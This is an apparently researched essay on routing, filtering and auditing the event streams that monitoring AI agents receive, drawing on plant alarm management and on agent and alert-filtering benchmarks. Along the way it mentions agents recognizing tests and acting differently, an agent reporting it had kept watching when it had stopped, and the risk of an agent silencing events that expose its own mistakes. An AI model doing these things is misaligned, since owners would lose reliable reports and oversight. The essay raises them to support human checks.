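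Broken scoring can make an agent look worse or better than it is. Zhu and colleagues excluded ten tasks because the scoring program had sometimes recorded a zero without running. They also found that some scores might be too high, because some workloads contained the same task more than once and a file the agent made for one copy could earn credit for another. Before testing the agent, an owner should run the scoring program on one response known to be right and one known to be wrong.

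An agent may also recognize the test and behave differently. Invented company names, repeated events and impossible dates would all reveal the test. The agent could then act more carefully than usual or learn when the important event tends to come. *SentinelBench* includes 20 tasks in which the expected event never happens, partly because an agent could otherwise score well by always reporting success shortly before the end. Realistic planted events make the test harder to recognize, and the owner can check them by asking another model to pick them out from the recorded traffic. If that model does much better than chance, the agent can probably identify them too.

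The most convincing check is to run a second copy of the agent on live traffic. The copy receives the same events as the people or agent now doing the job, but the harness records its actions without carrying them out. If the copy misses more real events than it missed planted ones of the same kind at the same load, the test was too easy or the agent recognized it as a test, and the limit should be lowered. This check won't catch everything, because a copy whose emails are never answered may eventually work out that nobody is receiving them.

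## Deciding which events an agent should receive

An agent that can handle three events a minute will fall behind if it receives twenty. Its owner could run more copies, but that costs more than first finding out which of the twenty need the agent. Industrial plants make this decision for alarms through rationalization, in which a team checks every alarm against written rules.

### The questions plants ask about each alarm

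*Who should participate in alarm rationalization?*, a guide from the safety consultancy exida, recommends a review team of four or five members: an experienced operator, engineers who know the process, production and the control system, and a facilitator who applies the rules consistently and has no stake in the unit under review. Safety and maintenance specialists join when needed. exida warns that the review rarely succeeds without the operator. Besides the engineers' knowledge of what an alarm should detect, the team needs the operator's knowledge of what people actually do when it sounds.

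The team asks roughly the same questions about every alarm:

- Is the condition abnormal?
- What should the operator do about it?
- What happens if the operator does nothing?
- How much time is there to act, and is that enough?
- Does another alarm report the same condition, and if so, which one points more clearly to the cause?

Emerson's *Alarm Rationalization* (2019) doesn't count acknowledging the alarm, watching the control system work or writing in a logbook as a response, because none of these affects the problem. Rockwell Automation's *Alarm Rationalization and Implementation* considers only direct consequences, which occur without a second failure. If an operator would need longer to respond than the process allows, the plant should automate the response instead of adding an alarm.

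A signal that fails the review can still reach the operator as an alert. Rockwell Automation adds two categories for expected conditions: prompts, which call for action (for example, when a batch is waiting for its next ingredient), and messages, which require no action.

For each alarm it keeps, the team records the likely causes, the consequence, a way to confirm that the alarm is real, the right response and the time available. These go into a master alarm database with the alarm's priority and trigger level. E2G's *Reduction of Nuisance Alarms by Implementing the Alarm Management Lifecycle* also advises recording the reason for each deletion. In Chemical Processing's *Avoid the Domino Effect*, Sands and Stauffer write that many engineers are afraid to remove an alarm because "it was obviously put there for a reason". The database lets them look up the reason.

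Emerson estimates that the work can take five people up to eight weeks for a typical unit. Teams save time by reviewing one reactor or compressor and copying the results to similar ones.

### How consequence and time set the priority

Operators use priority to decide which of several alarms to deal with first. Teams usually set it with a grid that combines the severity of the consequence with the time available. In Rockwell Automation's example, damage below $50,000 is minor, damage up to $500,000 is major, and anything above that is severe. Injuries and pollution have their own scales. An event gets no alarm if inaction would have no consequence.

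| Time to respond | Minor | Major | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 30 minutes | Rework the alarm | Rework the alarm | Rework the alarm |
| 15 to 30 minutes | Medium | Medium | High |
| 5 to 15 minutes | Medium | High | Highest |
| Less than 5 minutes | High | Highest | Invalid, redesign |

A leak that would do $200,000 of damage gets high priority if the damage is ten minutes away and medium priority if it is 20 minutes away. Alarms in the top row come too early to be urgent, so the team delays them until closer to the time for action. The bottom right cell is invalid because a plant shouldn't depend on someone preventing a death or a huge loss within five minutes.

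The recommended mix is about 80% low priority, 15% medium and 5% high, which Buddaraju also used in the experiment with working operators. IChemE Safety Centre's *Lead Process Safety Metrics Alarm Rationalisation* (2021) suggests that a plant with a much larger share of high-priority alarms is either grossly unsafe or has set its priorities wrongly. The mix is meant for checking results over a month or more. Using it as a quota would force a team to downgrade real emergencies whenever they exceeded 5% of alarms.

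### Results from plants

Scofield, Blauvelt-Heilaman and Chambers, in *From alarm floods to highly protected status*, describe an alarm review at a Solvay chemical plant in Pasadena, Texas. Nuisance alarms had been so frequent that the plant left its alarm horn off, and operators sometimes failed to notice that essential equipment had stopped. The team reviewed about 9,000 alarms in six months, meeting twice a month for at most five and a half hours. That is less than half a minute of meeting time per alarm, so the team presumably copied many results from one alarm to another. The alarm load fell by 84%, and the plant turned the horn back on.

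The reductions reported at other plants vary widely. Automation World's *35 Percent Reduction in Alarms at an Oil Refinery* (2012) describes the Irving Oil refinery in Canada. Al-Mutairi, Isac and colleagues, who work for Kuwait's national refining company, report that one part of a refinery had been producing over 450 alarms an hour per operator, and that the count fell more than thirtyfold. If that reduction applies to the hourly rate, each operator still received up to 15 alarms an hour, or 2.5 every ten minutes. The refinery had just finished commissioning its new units, so some of the alarms would probably have stopped without any changes to the alarm system.

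Emerson (2026) reports that the Rompetrol refinery in Romania went from more than two million alarms a month to fewer than 50,000, leaving each operator with 3.5 every ten minutes. That rate is above the two that ISA-18.2 treats as the most an operator can manage in steady operation, though Emerson, which supplied the software, says it is within recommended limits.

The best account of what happened to the rejected alarms comes from a Baker Hughes plant near Liverpool. According to Control Global, the team reviewed 6,430 alarms in three weeks and rejected 2,193, about a third. It turned 673 into alerts, 340 into log entries, 10 into messages and 3 into prompts, and disabled the others. Enabled alarms fell by only 19%, perhaps because many of the rejected ones were already off. Control Global reports more than 4.5 alarms per ten minutes before the project but gives no rate for afterwards.

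These results don't show how much the full review contributed. Hollifield writes in *Understand and Cure High Alarm Rates* that 60% to 80% of alarm occurrences typically come from 10 to 30 alarms, so repairing those few can produce most of the drop. Companies also tend to publish their successes. Scofield and colleagues, Control Global and Emerson's account of Rompetrol also don't compare how often floods occurred before and after.

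### Why floods can survive the review

That last omission matters because, as Hewitt and Andow found, a thorough review doesn't reliably prevent floods. Beebe, Ferrer and Logerot explain in *Alarm Floods and Their Connection to Plant Incidents* that most floods come when the process changes state, for example when a unit shuts down. A low-flow alarm is useful while a pump should be running, but not once someone has switched it off. A team that reviews alarms one at a time, with normal running in mind, will keep that alarm.

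In Hollifield's example week, two floods lasting 70 minutes in total contain 252 alarms. An operator who can handle ten alarms in ten minutes would probably leave 182 of the 252 unanswered, nearly a fifth of the week's total.

Emerson recommends also deciding when each alarm matters. In its example, a steam generator counts as running if at least two of three flows are above a set level. When it isn't running, the control system withholds the alarms for low flow, low pressure and low level. It keeps the alarms for high pressure and high level, because neither should occur in an idle generator. Emerson, which sells software for this method, says it is the only one proven to control alarm floods.

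Chemical Processing's *How Good Are Techniques For Handling Abnormal Situations?* (2021) describes a test of such alarms with eleven working operators. In a simulated ethylene plant, a compressor failed and a valve then stuck open while the display showed it closed. Operators received either about 250 alarms or about five that depended on the state of the plant. They reported a much lower workload with five, but the plant burned off about as much gas before they found the stuck valve, so there is no clear sign that fewer alarms helped them find it sooner. Automating most of the shutdown steps reduced both the workload and the amount of gas burned off.

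### Four routes for an agent's events

A similar review could give each type of event that an agent might receive one of four routes:

- **Interrupt now.** The harness delivers the event at the agent's next step, or stops the current step.
- **Digest.** The harness holds the event and delivers it with others at a fixed time, such as every 15 minutes.
- **On request.** The agent gets no notice but can search for the event.
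- **Log only.** The event goes into a record for people, and the agent's ordinary searches don't return it.

Agent software already contains similar mechanisms. In *Don't Sleep, Keep Watch* (2026), a second model monitors the screen while an agent operates a computer, and estimates the probability that something important, such as an error, has appeared. If the estimate exceeds a fixed threshold, the software cancels the agent's reasoning and restarts the step from the new screen. *Qwen-UI-Agent Technical Report* (2026) describes a harness that processes phone notifications in short time windows, drops low-value ones and records the source, urgency and available actions for the rest. The notification policy that Froger and colleagues used also has an on-request route.

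*Proactive Memory for Event-Driven LLM Agents* (2026) uses a model to decide whether to act on each event. The software also records the events it doesn't act on, for the good reason that they may show that a person's habits or circumstances have changed.

Nobody appears to have tested a plant-style alarm review on an agent's events, so the procedure here is a proposal. If the agent doesn't need to respond to an event, the event goes only to the log, unless it could help explain another event, in which case the agent can request it. If the agent does need to respond, the deadline determines whether the event can wait for a digest or must interrupt. For example, if a digest arrives every 15 minutes and takes up to five minutes to work through, an event may wait 20 minutes for a response, so an event with a ten-minute deadline must interrupt. If even an interruption would be too slow, ordinary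 software should respond instead of the agent.

Rockwell Automation's grid can then set the order in which waiting interruptions reach the agent. The grid marks events with more than 30 minutes to spare for rework, and many of these can go into a digest. Digests should be short because models make more mistakes with large batches.

Emails are harder to route than alarms because they don't arrive with a fixed type. A rule or a small model has to sort them first, and its mistakes should count towards the missed-event rate. Anything it can't identify should go into the digest, since an unfamiliar message may be the first sign of a new problem.

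One named person should own the list of routes, normally whoever answers for the work if the agent fails. The review also needs someone who handled these events before the agent did, the engineer who maintains the harness, and someone from each team whose systems send events. Emerson reports that filling in the database before the meetings doubles the pace, so a language model could draft the records in advance, though people should still approve them.

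Anyone, including the agent, could propose a change, but only the owner should be able to approve it. An agent that could change its own routes might silence the events that reveal its mistakes. The IChemE Safety Centre suggests checking proposed changes against the past month or year of alarms, and an agent's owner can do the same with recorded traffic. Siemens' *Setting a new standard in alarm management* (2021) recommends recording who made each change, along with the old and new values, and regularly comparing the running settings with the approved list.

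### A worked example with server events

Consider an invented agent that looks after an online shop's servers and receives 1,200 events an hour. At 12 seconds each, one hour's events would take it four hours. The team's records might look like this:

| Event type | Per hour | If nobody acts | Agent's response | Time available | Route |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine status, such as "backup finished" | 900 | Nothing happens | None | Not applicable | Log only |
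| Unstable check on the image server | 200 | Some product pictures may be missing | Request a picture, and restart the server if none arrives | 1 hour | Digest |
| Application can't reach the orders database | 80 | Customers can't place orders | Run a test query, then switch to the standby database | 10 minutes | Interrupt now |
| Unrelated faults, such as a nearly full disk | 20 | The server stops saving data | Delete temporary files | 4 hours | Digest |

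The last row shows only one of the 20 unrelated faults. Each type of fault needs its own record, and some would interrupt the agent. A full record also names likely causes, which for the database errors are a database crash or a broken network connection. The test query helps confirm that the fault is real. The record ends with the reason for the route, the person who approved it and the date of the next review.

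Logging the status messages creates a new risk that nobody will notice if the backup stops running and its message stops too. The team should have ordinary software send an event if no backup has finished by 3 a.m. Plant reviews also find missing alarms, and Emerson recommends looking at measurements that have no alarm as well as those that do.

The agent still receives 300 events an hour, which would take the whole hour to handle at 12 seconds each. As the earlier queue calculation showed, an agent with no spare time keeps falling further behind. The 80 database errors alone would take 16 minutes, longer than their ten-minute deadline. Yet each error passes the review because it signals a real problem with a clear response. The team can't keep only the database's own alert and drop these errors, since a network fault could cause the same errors while the database was healthy. To cut the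 300 further, the team has to remove repeats and group related events.

### How the review goes wrong

Teams can mark too much as urgent. At Solvay's plant, most alarms had the highest priority by default, so operators couldn't use priority to tell which alarms were most urgent. Emerson warns that teams also inflate priorities by imagining a second failure on top of the first. With an agent, the easiest way to make this mistake is to trust the sender's label, because every team thinks its alerts are important. The approved record should therefore determine each event's route.

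The opposite mistake is to remove an event because it is rare or usually false. Octave's *Taming the wild alarm system* describes a customer who wanted to give low priority to an alarm that warned a person might be caught in a coal conveyor, because faulty equipment usually set it off. The right response was to repair the sensor. An agent's owner could easily make the same mistake by dropping every event type that the agent seldom acts on. If one event in 500 needs a response, ignoring all 500 is correct for 99.8% of them but misses the one that needs a response.

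A warning can also matter to operators only at certain times, so a single permanent route for it would sometimes be wrong. Slaugenhaupt gives the example of a pressure sensor that reports a fault in its own electronics. Maintenance staff can usually deal with the fault, but during a critical step the operators may need to know at once.

Some records list no usable response. E2G describes a detector that correctly reported oil in the water returning to a boiler. The operator, who had seen many false alarms, silenced this one and did nothing, and the boiler shut down a few hours later. E2G argues that a written procedure with a way to check the reading would have changed the outcome. For an agent, "monitor the situation" is no better than acknowledging the alarm. The response should be a specific action that the agent has the tools and permission to take. If the agent can only call an engineer,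 ordinary software can do that faster.

Finally, the list goes out of date. Octave found a reactor with an alarm that was supposed to warn operators before the automatic shutdown, but both were set at 350 degrees. An agent's list can also fail without anyone noticing. If a software update changes "backup failed" to "backup incomplete", a rule that looks for the old wording will stop matching. Reading a random sample of logged events every week would catch some of these failures, as would reviewing the list whenever a system that sends events changes.

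## Removing repeats and grouping related events

In the online-shop example, 300 events an hour still reach the agent after the review. Most are repeats from one unstable check or database errors that probably share a cause. Plants use deadbands and delays to stop a single alarm from sounding repeatedly, and suppression and grouping when one fault sets off many different alarms.

### Deadbands and delays

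An alarm often chatters because a reading hovers around the alarm's limit. Suppose a tank's high-level alarm sounds at 80% full and clears as soon as the level falls below 80%. Ripples on the surface can then set it off dozens of times an hour. A deadband is a gap between the level that triggers the alarm and the level that clears it. If the alarm sounds at 80% but clears only below 75%, a level that wanders between 78% and 82% produces one alarm.

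A deadband doesn't help with short spikes from a normal level, because each spike counts as a new alarm. Plants handle these spikes with an on-delay, which delays the alarm until the reading has stayed over its limit for some time. The OPC Foundation's *B.1.5 Example for On-Delay, Off Delay and ReAlarmTime* describes a motor that briefly draws a large current when it starts. The on-delay prevents an alarm during this surge, but the alarm still sounds if the current stays high. An off-delay keeps an alarm active through brief returns to normal. Some alarms also sound again if they are still active after a set time, in case nobody has dealt with the problem.

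An on-delay can be a number of consecutive readings, n. Suppose each reading has a probability p of being over the limit, regardless of the readings before it. To get n in a row, the system must first get n − 1 in a row and then take one more reading. With probability p, that reading is also over the limit and the alarm sounds. Otherwise the count starts again. If Eₙ is the average number of readings until the alarm, then

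Eₙ = Eₙ₋₁ + 1 + (1 − p)Eₙ, with E₀ = 0,

which gives

Eₙ = (1 − pⁿ) / ((1 − p)pⁿ).

The table compares normal operation, where 5% of readings exceed the limit by chance, with a strong fault and a weaker one.

| Consecutive readings needed | Wait for a false alarm (p = 0.05) | Wait to detect a strong fault (p = 0.9) | Wait to detect a weaker fault (p = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 readings | 1.1 | 2 |
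| 2 | 420 | 2.3 | 6 |
| 3 | 8,420 | 3.7 | 14 |

With one reading a minute, requiring three in a row over the limit cuts false alarms from one every 20 minutes to roughly one every six days. Detection takes under three minutes longer for the strong fault and twelve minutes longer for the weaker one. Adnan (2013), in *Performance Assessment and Systematic Design of Industrial Alarm Systems*, criticizes the common belief that a delay slows all alarms equally. Adnan also analyses a more forgiving rule, which might require three of the last four readings to be over the limit, so that one normal reading doesn't restart the count.

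These figures depend heavily on the readings being independent. Adnan makes the same assumption and calls it somewhat restrictive. Tulsyan, Alrowaie and Gopaluni (2017), in *Design and Assessment of Delay Timer Alarm Systems for Nonlinear Chemical Processes*, point out that real processes have complex correlations and that automatic controllers add strong ones. Suppose 5% of normal readings still exceed the limit, but after one does, the next has an 80% chance of doing so. Starting from a reading below the limit, the average wait for a single exceedance is 95 readings, and the average wait for three in a row is only 151, compared with 8,420 if readings were independent. Anyone setting a delay should therefore test it on recorded readings, including some from past faults, and count the false and late alarms.

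Even short delays can remove many alarms. *Classification of Methods to Reduce Clinical Alarm Signals for Remote Patient Monitoring* (2023) cites an intensive-care study in which a 14-second delay halved false alarms. Among 316,688 alarms in a year of data from trauma patients, a two-second delay would have removed 25% and a five-second delay 49%.

An agent's harness can treat repeated health checks like a plant's readings and wait for three failures in a row before it creates an event. It shouldn't wait for repeats of a message that arrives only once, such as a customer's email or a notice that someone has deleted a database.

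The harness can also let the first event through and merge its repeats. *Smartphone Audio Based Distress Detection* (2026) describes software that listens for cries for help and alerts the user's friends. One volunteer's phone raised 1,197 false alarms in 13.5 hours. Merging alarms within 30 minutes of each other would have reduced these to 14. Across all ten volunteers, the total would have fallen from 2,180 to 64, and a 60-minute limit would have removed only nine more. But a real cry for help soon after a false alarm would be hidden in the same group. The harness should therefore let a repeat through if it is more severe than the first event or concerns something new.

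### Suppression and shelving

State-based suppression withholds alarms that are uninformative in the plant's current state, such as the low-pressure alarm on Emerson's idle steam generator. During a planned restart, a harness could similarly hold back "server unreachable" events for the restarting servers. The rule should cover only events the restart explains, so that a report of a full disk still gets through. It also needs a time limit, because otherwise the harness would keep hiding real failures if someone forgot to mark the restart as finished.

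An operator can also shelve a single alarm by hand, for example while a broken sensor awaits replacement. The system records who shelved the alarm and why, and brings it back after a set time. An engineer could shelve the image server's check for four hours while repairing the server. An agent might ask to shelve an event, but a person should approve the request, for the same reason that an agent shouldn't choose its own routes.

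### Grouping by first cause and matching past floods

When one fault spreads through a plant, it sets off alarms in roughly the order in which it reaches each part. *A Framework for Plant Topology Extraction Using Process Mining and Alarm Data* (Neshastegaran, Norouzifar and Izadi, 2020) uses this order to reconstruct the fault's path. The method keeps only the first appearance of each alarm, since later ones just confirm that the fault is still affecting the same place. For example, it reduces a flood of alarms A, B, A, A, C and B to A, B and C.

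Telephone companies have used similar groups to show engineers fewer alarms. *Discovering Representative Attribute-stars via Minimum Description Length* (2022) describes a system that searched old alarm logs for alarms that often follow one another. In one of its rules, a low-signal alarm accounts for two others, so when all three appear, engineers see only the low-signal alarm. The system did not take into account how the devices were connected, and experts had to work out which alarm in a rule was the cause.

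The first alarm isn't always the cause. Venkidasalapathy and Kravaris (2021), in *Hidden Markov Model Based Approach for Diagnosing Cause of Alarm Signals*, note that measurement noise, alarm settings and the size of the fault can change the order in which alarms appear. In the server example, the application might report errors within seconds while the database's own monitor runs once a minute. A group should therefore label its first event as the first seen rather than as the cause, and let the agent look up the other events.

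A plant can also compare a new flood with old ones and show the operator what the most similar one turned out to be. Adnan describes adapting the Smith–Waterman algorithm, which biologists use to compare DNA. The algorithm lines up two sequences, rewarding matching items and penalizing gaps. If an old flood was "pump stopped, low flow, low pressure, high temperature" and the new one so far is "pump stopped, low pressure", the two still match well, with one gap where "low flow" is missing. The adapted version also considers when the alarms occurred.

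Venkidasalapathy and Kravaris instead train a statistical model on the alarm sequences that each known fault produces. In a simulated chemical plant, the model identified faults accurately even from short parts of a sequence, which would give an operator more time to respond. But the method assumes only one fault occurs at a time. Neshastegaran and colleagues used the same simulated plant, so neither result shows how well these methods would work on the messier alarm logs of a real plant.

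Senja, Razavi Zadegan and Leitner (2026), in *ARGUS*, built an agent that investigates server alerts and gave it up to three similar past incidents with each alert. They set a fairly strict threshold for similarity because alerts about unrelated problems often use the same words, and a misleading match could lead the agent to the wrong diagnosis. The agent named the right cause in all ten test scenarios, but it also had live data and written procedures, and the test didn't isolate the effect of the matches. ARGUS takes alerts from a queue one at a time, which prevents interruptions but doesn't merge related alerts. If eighty alerts about one failure entered the queue, the agent would investigate eighty times, so grouping has to happen before alerts enter the queue.

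### The server example after grouping

The team can now reduce the agent's 300 hourly events to 25.

| Event type | Before | What the harness does | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unstable check on the image server | 200 | Puts one summary in each 15-minute digest | 4 |
| Application can't reach the orders database | 80 | Delivers the first error at once and adds the others to its record | 1 |
| Unrelated faults | 20 | Delivers each one separately | 20 |

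At 12 seconds each, 25 events take five minutes of the agent's hour. The actual time would be somewhat longer, since a summary of 50 failed checks takes longer to read than a single failure. The summary should give the number of failures, the times of the first and last, and whether the latest check succeeded, which the agent would otherwise have to work out from 50 separate events.

The harness needs a rule for when to interrupt the agent again about the group of database errors. It could do so if errors begin to come from another application, or if they are still arriving five minutes after the first. Without such a rule, an agent that had switched to the standby database might never learn that the switch hadn't worked. That information is worth the second or third event that the rule would add in a bad hour.

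### Results from working cloud systems

The best results from real operations come from a large internet company where, on average, more than 70% of systems produced at least 200 alerts a minute. *AlertGuardian* (Yu, Mai and colleagues, 2026) found that many of these alerts were unrelated to failures. Some were active almost all the time because their limits were too sensitive. Others came at regular times, such as during a nightly restart.

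The filter built by Yu and colleagues learns which alerts behave like constant background noise. It adds an imaginary alert that sounds every minute, measures how often each real alert appears alongside it, and discards the real alerts that resemble it. The filter also replaces details such as a machine's ID number with a general label, so it can recognize the same alert from thousands of machines. Yu and colleagues chose a small, specialized model for this because a language model would have been too slow and expensive.

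The filter was trained on six days of alerts from each of four services and tested on the next three days. It removed 93.8% to 95.5% of alerts. Keeping only alerts marked as severe removed about 84% to 85%. Two earlier methods, one based on clusters and the other on similar alerts within a minute, removed fewer alerts than the filter (87% to 91%) but discarded more of the critical ones.

In one gaming system in daily use, a filter cut alerts from 300,000 a day to about 15,000. Its F1 score for critical alerts was 0.92, which combines the share of critical alerts that the filter keeps with the share of kept alerts that are critical. With that score, the filter could be losing no critical alerts or as many as 15% of them. Losing 15% might be harmless if the system raises several alerts for each failure, but it would be serious if the system raises only one.

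A language model then reads the remaining alerts from each minute along with the company's own documents. It decides whether anyone needs to act and, if so, writes one summary with a likely cause and a solution. On one of the four services, it was right about the need for action 98.5% of the time and about the cause 90.5% of the time. Without the company's documents, these figures fell to 86.5% and 82.5%. The average time to recover from a failure dropped from 156 minutes to 21 after the company introduced the system, but other improvements may have contributed to the drop.

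Yu and colleagues also had language models suggest repairs to the rules that produced the noise. Engineers accepted 375 of the 1,174 suggestions, including more than 80% of those that merged duplicate rules but only 8% to 14% of those that added time conditions, such as silencing an alert during a nightly spike. This is a good reason to begin with duplicates. Time conditions are easier to get wrong because the traffic that makes an alert harmless at 2 a.m. one week may be different the next.

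### Waking an agent when something changes

An agent that repeatedly checks a page for news creates its own repeats, because most checks find nothing new. Maldaner and colleagues compared two ways to wait in their benchmark of monitoring tasks. With the first tool, the agent looked at a web page, slept for a time it chose and looked again. With the second, it described a condition, such as the arrival of a new email, and paused until software found a match. Once a second, the software compared the page's text with an earlier copy, and if it found new changes, it asked a language model only whether they met the condition.

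The results for GPT-5.4 show a much larger effect on cost than on completion.

| | Sleep and check | Wake on a condition |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed, up to 10 minutes | 68% | 75% |
| Median cost per task | $1.17 | $0.23 |
| Tasks completed, up to 40 minutes | 56% | 69% |
| Median cost per task | $4.65 | $0.48 |

Each percentage comes from 100 tasks, so chance could easily explain the difference in completion on the shorter tasks, but the difference in cost is far too large to be chance. Part of the cost difference arose because agents with the sleep tool chose poor intervals, often sleeping for only five or ten seconds or not at all. A harness that enforced longer intervals would also have saved money, but it would have detected events later.

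GPT-5.4 with the sleep tool also tended to stop before the event happened. For example, it reported that it had checked the chats and found nothing, when the task was to keep watching. On tasks where the event never came, it succeeded 70% of the time, compared with 95% when it could wait for a condition. Frequent checks that find nothing may therefore make an agent more likely to stop watching.

When it woke on a condition, the agent typically reacted 9 seconds later on the shorter tasks and 16 seconds later on the longer ones. On tasks that required it to act, such as by opening each conversation to look for an attachment, it succeeded 50% of the time, compared with 60% with the sleep tool. The software could read only the text on the current page, so it could miss anything that needed a click. The two older or smaller models in the test completed about as many tasks either way, but waking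 on a condition cut their cost roughly in half.

### What a filter loses

The most detailed account of what a filter loses comes from *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (Canale, November 2026). Canale simulated a company of 200 people, modelled on what Google has published about its infrastructure, and hid attacks among more than 400,000 log events a day. Ordinary software first combined suspicious events about the same person, device or program into about 85 alerts a day. A language model then read each alert with some of the events behind it and could close it as harmless.

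The first stage shows that discounting repeats can reduce false positives but can also hide attacks. Canale gave less weight to signals from rules that fired often, which cut false positives from 290 a day to 30 without lowering the share of attacks detected. But when employees installed 300 harmless new programs a day, the warning for an unfamiliar program became so common that it carried almost no weight, and detection of attacks that used new malicious programs fell from 70% to 5%.

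The language model removed about 90% of the remaining false positives, reducing them from 32.7 a day to about 3, but it also lost many real attacks. Of the 39 attacks that the first stage had detected in the test period, Gemini 3.1 flash-lite removed every alert for 17 (44%), and Gemini 4 did so for 12 (31%). An evaluation that counted only false positives would have missed these losses and rated the filter highly successful.

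Canale then limited which alerts the model could close. The software gave each alert a risk score, and the model could close an alert only if that score was below 0.9 and the model's own confidence rating was at least 0.9. With flash-lite, this recovered 6 of the 17 lost attacks but added 4.6 false positives a day.

The complete system did better. It sent rare, severe signals and all alerts with a risk of 0.9 or more straight to people, and Gemini 4 could close other alerts only under the same confidence rule. In three simulated two-day periods, the first stage detected 127 attacks, of which 102 reached people regardless of what the model decided. The other 25 depended on the model's decisions, and it missed none. False positives fell from 17.8 a day to 5.8.

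The fixed rules account for only part of this result. The complete system also linked related accounts, devices and programs, so one attack often produced several alerts. Gemini 4 closed 109 alerts that contained evidence of an attack, but each of those attacks had another alert that stayed open. Without the rules on confidence and risk, it would have closed every alert for four attacks. Because duplicates can preserve evidence in this way, merging too many alerts before a fallible filter is risky, since one wrong decision could then remove every trace of a problem.

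Gemini 4 had no losses in the first 25 cases, which was compatible with a true loss rate of up to 11%. In three new simulated periods, it lost 4 of the 23 attacks that depended on it. Rules based on a model's stated confidence can also fail completely. Canale trained small models for the same job, and they gave a confidence of 0.9 for every answer, so the confidence rule never stopped them from closing anything.

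The simulation has other limits. The simulated company had about 49 attacks a day, far more than a real company of 200 people would have, and its logs had none of the gaps found in real logs. The complete system detected 88% of attacks of the types its rules were written for, but only 17% of other types. On a real set of login records, Canale's methods found the known intruders only once without exceeding 100 false positives a day, although those records came from a single source, so the software had little to link. The simulation is still strong evidence that a language model can discard a large share of important events while appearing to work well, but the exact percentages will differ elsewhere.

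### Auditing what a filter discards

An agent can't report an event that never reached it, so the owner has to check the filter separately. The procedure proposed here combines the methods above. First, the harness saves every event it discards, merges or delays, along with the rule or model responsible. For a merged event, it should also record the group.

For the weekly review of logged events, someone who knows the work should take a separate random sample of the events logged under each rule, because a single sample of all discarded events would consist almost entirely of routine messages such as "backup finished". The reviewer should see discarded events mixed with ones that got through, without knowing which are which, and mark those that needed a response. For merged events, the reviewer should open some of the groups and check whether the events in them belong together.

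Checking a random sample of logged messages can miss important ones if they are rare. In the server example, the harness sends 21,600 status messages a day straight to the log. If a reviewer reads 299 of them at random and finds nothing important, probably fewer than 1% matter, but 1% would still be 216 messages a day. Reading the 299 messages at half a minute each would take about two and a half hours.

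The owner should therefore also work backwards from known problems. After every incident, including those that customers reported first, someone should search the events discarded in the hours before it. If they find a useful warning, the team should correct the rule that removed it and check what else that rule removed. Yu and colleagues similarly used the company's incident reports to decide which alerts had been critical. This method misses problems that nobody noticed, so the owner also needs to replay past incidents and planted events through the filter. Some of these should be of kinds the rule writers didn't anticipate, because Canale's system did badly on unfamiliar attacks.

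Filters should be scored by the number of incidents they leave without any event, as in Canale's count of lost attacks. Removing 79 of 80 database errors loses nothing if the filter delivers the other one in time, but removing the only warning of a full disk is a failure, even though it is just one event.

Between reviews, the harness can count what each rule discards. A rule that suddenly removes ten times as many events as usual may be hiding a new fault, and one that removes nothing may be out of date. The owner should decide beforehand what to do when an audit finds a wrongly discarded event. One workable policy is to switch off any rule that has hidden an urgent event until someone has corrected the rule and replayed the incident. The agent will then receive more events for a while, so it needs enough spare capacity to handle them.

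## Limiting what tool outputs and history add to the context

Filtering and grouping cut the online shop's events to 25 an hour, but investigating them can add far more text to the agent's context than the events themselves contain. To investigate an alert, the agent searches logs, queries a database or looks up recent changes, and each output may lead to another query. Every output stays in the context until the harness removes it.

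### How a few alerts fill the context

Suppose 40 alerts get through in a bad hour and the agent makes three queries about each. If each query returns 4,000 tokens, the 120 outputs add 480,000 tokens to the context. The alerts, at 300 tokens each, add only 12,000. If each query returned a 500-token extract with a link to the full result, the outputs would add 60,000.

The model rereads its context at every step, so tool output is processed many times. Over 120 steps with one query each, the model would process about 29 million tokens of tool output with the full results and about 3.6 million with the extracts.

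Follow-up queries can multiply these figures. If each query leads to b more on average, then q initial queries produce a total of

q(1 + b + b² + …) = q / (1 − b)

as long as b is below 1. If half of all queries lead to one more, 120 queries become 240, and their full results take up 960,000 tokens. At b = 0.8, there are 600 queries and 2.4 million tokens. At b = 1, the investigation has no natural end, so the harness should limit the number of queries per alert.

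Tool outputs make up most of the text in agents that researchers have measured. *The Complexity Trap* (Lindenbauer, Slinko et al., 2025) reports that they account for about 84% of the tokens in a coding agent's average turn. *Masking Stale Observations Helps Search Agents* (Zhang, Xu et al., 2026) reports more than 85% for search agents at the end of a run.

Microsoft's *Tool-space interference in the MCP era* describes a 2025 survey of 1,470 servers that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools. In test calls to 1,312 tools, half returned 98 tokens or fewer, but the mean was 4,431 because a few outputs were enormous. One tool averaged 557,766 tokens, more than GPT-5's entire 400,000-token window. Another 47 tools would fill that window within ten calls. The survey could test many popular services only to a limited extent because they require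 a login.

### LOCA-bench: the same task with more to read

*LOCA-bench* (Zeng, Huang and He, 2026) tests what happens when an agent's instructions stay the same but its tools return more. In one task, the agent must find final exam details on a course website and in emails, then enter them in a spreadsheet. Software generates versions of the task with few or many courses, and can add exempt courses and irrelevant announcements.

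The benchmark has 15 tasks at seven sizes, from 8,000 to 256,000 tokens, with five random versions of each task at every size. A script measures the size of a version by making the tool calls needed to read all the relevant information and counting the tokens returned. The agents use simulated email, calendar, database and shop services. A program checks the files and records the agents leave behind, and a task counts as completed only if everything is right.

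These are the success rates, each from 75 task versions:

| Model | 8,000 tokens | 32,000 | 64,000 | 128,000 | 256,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 96.0% | 84.0% | 65.3% | 34.0% | 14.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.0% | 60.0% | 52.0% | 38.7% | 21.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 64.0% | 40.0% | 36.0% | 21.3% | 17.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 78.7% | 61.3% | 45.3% | 10.7% | 6.7% |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 69.3% | 42.7% | 28.0% | 20.0% | 5.3% |
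| GLM-4.7 | 76.0% | 42.7% | 28.0% | 10.7% | 5.3% |
| Kimi K2 | 74.7% | 38.7% | 25.3% | 8.0% | 2.7% |

Beyond about 96,000 tokens, most models stopped making more tool calls even though there was more to read. In one run, an agent looking for certain products fetched the first 100, found no match and stopped, although the shop had more than 200. Other agents ignored the exam details in emails or changed column names they had been told to keep. Another agent correctly read a machine's vibration as 1.61 but later recorded it as 2.46.

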